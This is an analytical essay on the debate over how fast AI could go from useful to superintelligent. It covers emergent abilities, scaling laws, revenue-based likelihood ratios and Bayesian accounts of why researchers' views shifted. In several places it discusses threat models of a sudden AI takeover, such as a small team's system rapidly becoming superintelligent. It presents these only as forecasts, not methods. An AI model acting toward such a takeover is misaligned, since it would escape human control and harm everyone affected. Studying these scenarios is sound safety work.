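In 2022 and 2023, researchers studied the dispute between Gwern and the gradualists. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. Wei and colleagues collected published scores for five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

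GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores then rose sharply. Even the largest GPT-3 model had failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI's researchers had suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters and about eight times the training compute, did better than chance.

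The PaLM result partly supports each side. It weakens the idea that AI needs a missing ingredient, since scale alone solved a problem that experts had blamed on design. But the ability appeared late, with no earlier sign of it in the scores. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on several of these tasks was already falling in models that still scored no better than chance, but they noted that this did not explain the jumps in the scores or help predict them.

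Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps mostly come from strict scoring of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-3's arithmetic, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. They tested this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition:

- When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, instead of marking it simply right or wrong, the larger models improved smoothly.
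- When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the small models turned out to be slightly better than chance.
- In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two strict ways of scoring.
- They produced similar "emergent" jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing strict scores on purpose.

This is strong evidence that the underlying abilities usually improve smoothly, as Christiano had expected. It is weaker evidence about effects on the world, where all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% it succeeds in more than a third of attempts, and at 99.9% in nine out of ten. A gradual improvement on each step can therefore turn a nearly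 useless product into an excellent one.

Progress seems more sudden when developers space their models further apart. A commenter on the 2021 debate noted that an ability can improve along a continuous curve and still rise halfway up that curve between one model and the next, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. If a dangerous ability rose in the same way, nobody would see a weaker version first. Christiano would reply that competition fills such gaps. OpenAI left a gap between GPT-3's two largest versions, but it had few competitors in 2020.

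Both papers appeared years after views about takeoff had shifted, so they could not have caused the shift. They are only evidence about whether the people who had come to expect a continuous takeoff were right.

### Revenue as evidence

Around the start of 2023 Christiano suggested a way to score the two sides using money. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they earn less than that, but nobody specifies how much less. Christiano supposed that a believer in fast takeoff considers every power of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion equally likely for the point at which AI suddenly takes over. The calculation then has three steps:

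1. The range covers six powers of ten. When revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeover, two of the six have passed, and a third of the fast view's probability has gone.
2. The slow view predicted all of this, so it loses nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 2/3, or 3 to 2 in favour of slow takeoff.
3. At $100 billion, four of the six have passed. One third remains, and the ratio is 3 to 1.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to how AGI might work, rejected the method. He expected takeoff to last less than two years once people widely understood how to build AGI, but he didn't think language models were an early form of AGI, so his view implied nothing about their revenue. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays, so a surprising decay rate shouldn't count against the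 law. He also thought $1 billion was an uninformative figure, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion and computers had been taking its cheapest work since the 1990s.

Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. Byrnes could put the limit on weaker AI's revenue at a trillion dollars, but Christiano asked why a trillion would be possible but ten trillion would not. Christiano is right that a fast takeoff must become somewhat less likely as revenue grows, though Byrnes is right that the decline need not be even. For example, someone who always expected language models to become as important as the internet and then stop improving would have no reason to change their mind at $100 billion.

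### "Foom and Doom" and its replies

Byrnes returned to the argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025), two posts that defended something close to Yudkowsky's old scenario, in which a small team discovers a new kind of AI that quickly becomes superintelligent. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. By his account, they no longer asked whether the old scenario was true and were amazed that anyone had ever believed it. His percentage is one critic's impression, but it suggests how completely opinion among his colleagues had changed since 2014.

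Byrnes thought these researchers disagreed with him because they expected language models to scale all the way to superintelligence, and he didn't. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this was not an important part of his own reasoning. He gave about 65% to language models scaling to AI that could fully automate AI research, if that happened before 2035, and a much lower figure, perhaps 30%, to their scaling to superintelligence. He expected a takeoff of six months to a few years for other reasons:

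- What researchers had observed about language models and machine learning, which also gives some idea of how fast a later method might improve.
- His belief that computing power drives progress, so that people will first achieve something new with a great deal of it.
- The general pattern that people build a bad version of a technology before they build a good one.

The last reason is the main premise of Christiano's 2018 essay. Scaling results contributed to the other two, but Greenblatt would still have had a reason to expect continuity if language models had stopped improving.

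Unlike people who expected a fast takeoff, those who expected a slower one had predicted large investment in AI before AGI. He thought the investment since then justified a likelihood ratio of about two to one for slower takeoff, which he called "not a huge update". By that ratio, someone who had been 90% confident of a fast takeoff would fall only to about 82%.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a version of Byrnes's scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought other kinds of jump were more likely. He gave about a 10% chance that a new idea would bring at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI could automate AI research, and about 20% that one would do so at some point before extreme superintelligence. He suspected that people in AI safety underrated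 this possibility.

He also described how smooth scaling could end in a very quick takeoff. He estimated that ten times as much effective compute then improved a language model by about one standard deviation of human ability, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth. Near AGI, the same increase might be worth four to six standard deviations, enough to go from average to better than almost anyone alive. AI would then pass through the human range within months or perhaps weeks, even though developers had only kept adding compute.

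Another commenter thought that if a new method did replace language models, takeoff would probably be faster than the current trend implied. The commenter expected the method to work badly at first, but noted that usefulness could still jump. While an AI makes occasional mistakes, someone has to check its work, so the job costs at least as much as the checking. Once the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, that cost disappears almost at once.

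### Steeper curves since 2024

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, tracks the length of task that the best models complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time nearer four months. Epoch AI, which follows trends in AI, also reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

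Christiano's side can point out that progress stayed on a curve. No model in these series was ten years ahead of the one before, and anyone following them had regular warning of what was coming. But the curve became steeper, and a person extending the earlier trend in 2023 would have forecast much slower progress. One participant in the 2021 discussion had predicted something like this, arguing that new ideas seldom make a technology jump, because the first version is usually poor, but that they can change how quickly the technology improves afterwards. Progress sped up around the time developers started training models to reason through problems at length, which may be such an idea.

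The steeper slope also shortens the time between useful AI and very powerful AI, as Kokotajlo inferred from the GPT models. Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, takes seven doublings. That is almost four years at the pace since 2019, a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and 20 months if it takes 89 days, METR's figure. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so it could not tell from them whether the newest models had left the trend.

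Revenue has now passed the point that Christiano named. In August 2026, the *Business Times* reported that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had exceeded $40 billion, and Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. By Christiano's calculation, their combined rate of more than $100 billion is three-to-one evidence for a slow takeoff, which would lower a 30% estimate of a fast takeoff to about 12%.

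But the speed of the growth points toward a fast takeoff. Christiano had estimated AI revenue at about $1 billion for 2023 and expected $10 billion within two or three years. Revenue instead rose to $100 billion in about three years, more than quadrupling each year on average. In the crude model that adds AI output to human output, AI revenue would produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test if it kept quadrupling smoothly each year for about five more years, until it rivalled the whole world economy. If growth slowed to threefold a year along the way, the same model would give a slow takeoff.

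## How much can the order of events prove?

Researchers can't change their minds because of a result they haven't heard of, so if they already expected a slow takeoff before OpenAI published its scaling laws, the published laws did not start the shift. The table lists the dates of the beliefs beside those of the evidence.

| Date | What people believed or argued | What evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|
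| 2008 | Hanson argues for gradual, widely shared progress and Yudkowsky for a sudden jump | |
| 2012 | | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest |
| 2014 | Bostrom leans towards a fast or moderate takeoff | AI Impacts' first list of past jumps |
| 2016 | Daniel remembers no dominant view, and Christiano argues that AGI may need no new insight | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| Summer 2017 | Daniel hears staff at key organisations say that something has replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" | |
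| Late 2017 | | AlphaGo Zero and Baidu's scaling curves |
| February 2018 | Christiano puts a fast takeoff at about 30% and thinks much of the field disagrees | AI Impacts has verified about five large jumps |
| Spring 2019 | Some forum members treat a continuous takeoff as their default | GPT-2 |
| Autumn 2019, probably | Garfinkel records his doubts about sudden progress | A few people probably know OpenAI's scaling results |
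| January 2020 | | OpenAI publishes the scaling laws |
| April and May 2020 | | AI Impacts' full results, then GPT-3 |
| July 2020 | Garfinkel says average views have shifted since about 2017 | |
| Late 2021 | Christiano still puts a fast takeoff at about 30% | |

The signs of a shift begin in 2017, more than two years before the scaling-law paper of January 2020. They are scattered, and none shows that most researchers had moved by a particular date. But they are strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that safety researchers mostly expected a sudden jump until they read about the scaling laws. The laws may still have made people more confident in a view they already held, and some earlier evidence may have started the shift.

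### How far could each piece of evidence move someone?

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio.

A hypothetical researcher might have given slow takeoff a 30% chance in 2016, 60% in 2019 and 71% in 2021. These figures are invented for illustration.

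1. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 0.43 gives 3.5, so the move from 30% to 60% needs evidence 3.5 times as probable if a slow takeoff is coming as if a fast one is.
2. Evidence with a ratio of 1.6 then raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.4. That is a probability of 2.4 / 3.4, or about 71%.

If the researcher had seen the same evidence in the opposite order, the ratio of 1.6 would have raised their probability of a slow takeoff from 30% to about 41%. They would still have expected a fast takeoff until they saw the stronger evidence.

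The scaling laws could plausibly have supplied the ratio of 1.6. Suppose someone who expected a slow takeoff gave an 80% chance that error would keep falling smoothly as models grew, and someone who expected a fast one gave it 50%. The ratio of those chances is 1.6. GPT-3's results give a similar figure. Suppose someone who expected a fast takeoff thought AI was equally likely to leap ahead during any of the next five tenfold increases in computing power. GPT-3 extended the earlier trend through about two of them without a leap, which leaves three-fifths of that person's probability and gives a ratio of about 1.7. If that person had spread their guess over ten tenfold increases, the ratio would be only 1.25.

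It is much harder to get a ratio of 3.5 from the same results. If the slow view gave smooth curves a 90% chance, the fast view would have had to give them only about 26%, and no leading defender of fast takeoff is on record as expecting the curves to break. Yudkowsky later held that error can fall smoothly while ability jumps. Some readers drew the opposite lesson, as Kokotajlo did from the GPT models. Christiano's 30% did not change, which suggests that the net ratio was close to one for him.

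Christiano once worked out a ratio of this kind in public, for a different question. Around the start of 2023, he thought the rapid growth in deep learning's capabilities and funding was almost certain if large models were going to transform the world. If they weren't, he gave that growth a 25% chance, which he called generous, so the ratio was about four. His own probability that they would transform the world went from 25% to 50%, which tripled the odds. If several years of commercial success justified only that much of an update on a question they bore on directly, loss curves from 2020 probably didn't justify a ratio of 3.5 on takeoff.

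### Could earlier results in deep learning have done it?

A defender of the evidence-driven account can argue from earlier progress instead of the scaling laws. Between 2012 and 2017, neural networks became much better at recognising images, translating text and playing games, and one general method worked on many problems. Someone watching this might have gone from picturing AGI as a program that rewrites its own code over a weekend to picturing it as a network that developers train for months and then improve. The dates fit Daniel's memory of 2017, and Christiano cited trends in machine learning to support one of his premises.

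But the record was ambiguous. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, its most famous result, as evidence for fast takeoff, and Christiano eventually conceded that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its trend. If steady progress on images favoured slow takeoff by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the Go results favoured fast takeoff by the same ratio, someone who took account of both would not have changed their view.

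Deep learning was two years into its boom when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but the book didn't prompt much public argument that deep learning made a sudden jump less likely. In 2018, Christiano's readers mostly explained their change of mind with arguments about chimpanzees. The deep-learning record may have made the slow view easier to imagine, but there is little sign that it provided evidence with a ratio near 3.5.

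### Did people know something that outsiders didn't?

Some researchers had early access to the scaling results, so a belief that seems to predate the evidence may have formed after the believer saw it in private. Information did spread this way. Daniel remembered a period, probably in 2016 or 2017, when people around him were excited to hear that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning they expected AGI soon. Nobody was sure who these people were or how short their timelines were.

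That rumour was about when AGI would arrive, and by Kokotajlo's reasoning it should have made a fast takeoff seem more likely. The scaling experiments came too late to influence the staff Daniel heard talking in the summer of 2017, though knowledge of them could have influenced a few people in 2019.

Nobody can rule out that other unpublished results influenced people before 2018. But the same defence could be made for any claim that evidence changed people's views, unless somebody eventually says what they saw. By July 2020 the scaling laws were public and people were free to mention them. Garfinkel and Daniel disagreed about how much views had shifted, but neither attributed any shift to private results. Daniel did mention that people had begun to cite GPT-3 as a sign that transformative AI was coming soon.

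### Can a good argument justify a change without new data?

Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people don't know all of this, so they can reasonably change a probability by thinking harder about facts they already knew.

The chimpanzee comparison is an example. Suppose someone would give slow takeoff a 60% chance, except that they think the leap from apes to humans was 3.5 times as probable if intelligence naturally comes in jumps. That lowers their estimate to 30%. Then they read Christiano's essay and decide that natural selection wasn't aiming at technology, so the leap was about equally likely either way. Their estimate goes back up to 60%. That rise is as big as the larger move in the illustration, and they haven't learned any new facts about AI. A reader who was only partly convinced, and cut the ratio from 3.5 to 2, would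 go up to about 43%.

This means the researchers could rationally have changed their minds before 2020, but it does little to support the evidence-driven account, which claims that they moved because of new evidence. Arguments also differ from experiments in that people can only weigh the arguments somebody has written down. A careful reader in 2019 should therefore have allowed for the strong replies that MIRI's researchers might have written if they had found the time.

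### Old facts and new theories

Scientists sometimes count old facts as evidence for a new theory, which suggests another way to defend the evidence-driven account. The philosopher Clark Glymour gave three examples in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). Copernicus argued for his system from observations that astronomers had made over thousands of years. Newton used Kepler's laws, which were older than his theory of gravitation. Einstein argued in 1915 that his new theory of gravity explained why the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than astronomers expected. Astronomers had known about this extra shift for more than half a century, yet other physicists found the argument enormously forceful.

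Glymour showed that this is a problem for Bayesians. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T given evidence e is:

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

If everybody already knows e, then P(e) is 1, and so is P(e | T). The fraction P(e | T)/P(e) is then 1, so P(T | e) equals P(T) and the evidence has no effect. By this calculation, the already known facts about Mercury's orbit gave physicists no reason to believe Einstein's theory.

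One solution is to use the probability one would have given the evidence without knowing it. That works for a coin toss, because there was a time before the toss, but Glymour doubted that it works for Mercury. Astronomers grew confident of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit over decades, so there was no single moment just before they knew about it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the shift in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a noticeably larger figure around 1890, and Eric Doolittle reached nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a different method in 1912. The problem is even worse for the facts in the takeoff debate, because nobody can say how likely they would have thought a slow takeoff if they hadn't known that humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't.

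Glymour thought another answer was right in a sense, which was that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory accounts for the old fact. He added that the link between a theory and its evidence must be more than logical implication. Colin Howson rejected solutions of this kind and argued that ordinary Bayesian theory already solves the problem straightforwardly. They agreed that old facts can support a new theory, which is all the takeoff case requires.

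The evidence behind the shift toward expecting a slow takeoff might have been the history of technology and human evolution, which people applied to AI only when Christiano and Grace explained the connection. This is the most convincing version of the view that evidence caused the shift, because it fits both the dates and the reasons readers gave.

The account still has three weaknesses. Einstein's theory matched a specific measurement, while slow takeoff only makes the history of technology somewhat less surprising. Astral Codex Ten noted that Hanson had pointed out some of the same links in 2008, so the account has to explain why they persuaded many more people ten years later. Finally, Glymour observed that scientists who disagree about a new theory usually still agree about what would count as evidence for it, but takeoff researchers didn't. Bensinger thought the history of earlier inventions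 was close to irrelevant, so in his view Christiano's readers had been persuaded by a link that didn't exist.

### Credit for being early

People who expected a slow takeoff before 2020 deserve some credit if the later evidence supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that shows why. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same list, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in 10²⁹, so the second person must have had some way of knowing.

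Similarly, someone who wrote in 2016 that developers might reach AGI by scaling up known techniques could not have shaped that view to fit GPT-3, whereas someone who first said so in 2021 could have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought that the date itself adds nothing, because a person who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some independent reason for it, and that reason deserves the credit. For takeoff, the successful forecast mainly supports the premise that AI progress is not held up by one missing insight.

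The early forecasters deserve only limited credit, though, because they don't have a long record of correct predictions. They made a few broad ones, and Christiano's specific predictions about coding revenue and the Mathematical Olympiad turned out too low. They also predicted different things. Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought AI would need many specialised tools, and GPT-3 counts against that reason even if takeoff turns out to be slow.

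Smooth curves are also weaker evidence for the slow view if they were likely under the fast view too. If their probability was 80% under the slow view and 50% under the fast view, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and someone who was 60% confident in the slow view should move to 71%. If their probability under the fast view was 70%, the ratio is about 1.14, and the same person should move only to 63%. If it was 80% under both views, the ratio is 1 and nobody should move. Believers in fast takeoff had published hardly any forecasts about loss curves, so it isn't clear which of these cases is closest. In the 2023 discussion of AI revenue, one participant made this point about recent progress in general, saying that it had been only somewhat less likely under the fast view, never strongly ruled out.

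Both sides could also adjust their views afterwards. Believers in fast takeoff could say that the leap would come at a larger scale than anyone had tried, and believers in slow takeoff could decide that the measure that mattered was loss rather than three-digit subtraction. GPT-3 gives little support to either adjusted view, because each would have been changed to fit the results.

One weakness of early forecasters is that they want to be right. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) defends the unusual view that fitting a theory to existing data can have an advantage over predicting new data. One reason, as the encyclopedia describes it, is that nobody has manipulated the existing data to make a forecast come true. A milder version of this problem could affect the takeoff debate even without manipulation, because a person who has publicly predicted smooth progress has a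 motive to look for a smooth graph.

### What dates can miss

People usually publish an opinion well after forming it. Adamczewski wrote his paper in February 2019 and published it later, and Garfinkel's interview came out about a year after he recorded it. Beliefs therefore probably shifted somewhat earlier than the publication dates suggest, which makes the scaling laws a less likely cause of the shift and earlier evidence a more likely one. A change that appears in print in 2018, for example, might have been a response to AlphaGo in 2016.

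Few people wrote down a probability. Christiano did so more than once for the same definition, so his views are unusually easy to check, but he isn't typical. Most of the others wrote that something seemed likely, or had seemed less likely since they read an essay. Someone who went from 30% to 45% might call that a big change, while someone who went from 55% to 70% might not mention it.

Memories are weaker evidence than documents. Garfinkel was fairly confident that average views had moved, but he admitted he was "a bit fuzzy" about what his own had been. He and Daniel were also writing two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, when it was easy to believe they had expected something like it even if they hadn't.

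The people who wrote the most may have held unusual views. MIRI's researchers published little on takeoff between 2018 and 2021, so a count of posts from those years would underestimate how many people expected a fast takeoff. Many AI lab employees never posted.

### Explanations that don't involve evidence

New members, deference to leading figures, or a change in vocabulary could each have made the community's average view of takeoff speed appear to shift, and each would have produced a different pattern of dates.

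If newcomers caused the shift, long-standing members should have held roughly the same views in 2016 and 2021, and newer members' first writings should already have favoured slow takeoff. Average support for slow takeoff would have risen as the field hired people, without jumping after a particular paper or essay. Much of the record fits this pattern. Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano kept their positions, and Daniel thought that most people he knew had kept theirs. He also knew one influential researcher who expected AGI very soon in 2017 and sooner still a year later, the opposite of the trend Garfinkel described. But Garfinkel and some of Christiano's readers did change their views, so newcomers can't explain the whole shift.

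If people were deferring, many would suddenly change their views soon after a respected person stated an opinion, and they would tend to repeat that person's reasons. They would change their views much less in response to new data that the respected person hadn't commented on. The enthusiastic response to Christiano's essay fits this pattern, and so does the LessWrong user who lost confidence in fast takeoff because nobody had defended it. Daniel remembered seeing people in 2016 and 2017 interpret short, cryptic remarks at great length after hearing them second-hand from somebody who knew an expert, and sometimes nobody knew which expert.

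It can be rational to adopt a well-informed person's view. The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that scientists can treat a reputable colleague's published probability as a kind of evidence. The mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. If ten people expect a slow takeoff because Christiano does, all eleven opinions together are worth about as much as his alone, although on a forum they look independent.

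A change in vocabulary would be the easiest explanation to detect. After February 2018, people would have started calling a takeoff of a few years "slow", but their estimates of how long takeoff would take would hardly have changed. This must have happened to some extent, because at least one reader of Christiano's essay had understood the term differently until they saw his definition. But vocabulary can't explain the conversations of summer 2017, which came before the definition. It also can't explain why people started giving different reasons, for example by saying that they had misunderstood what chimpanzees show about AI.
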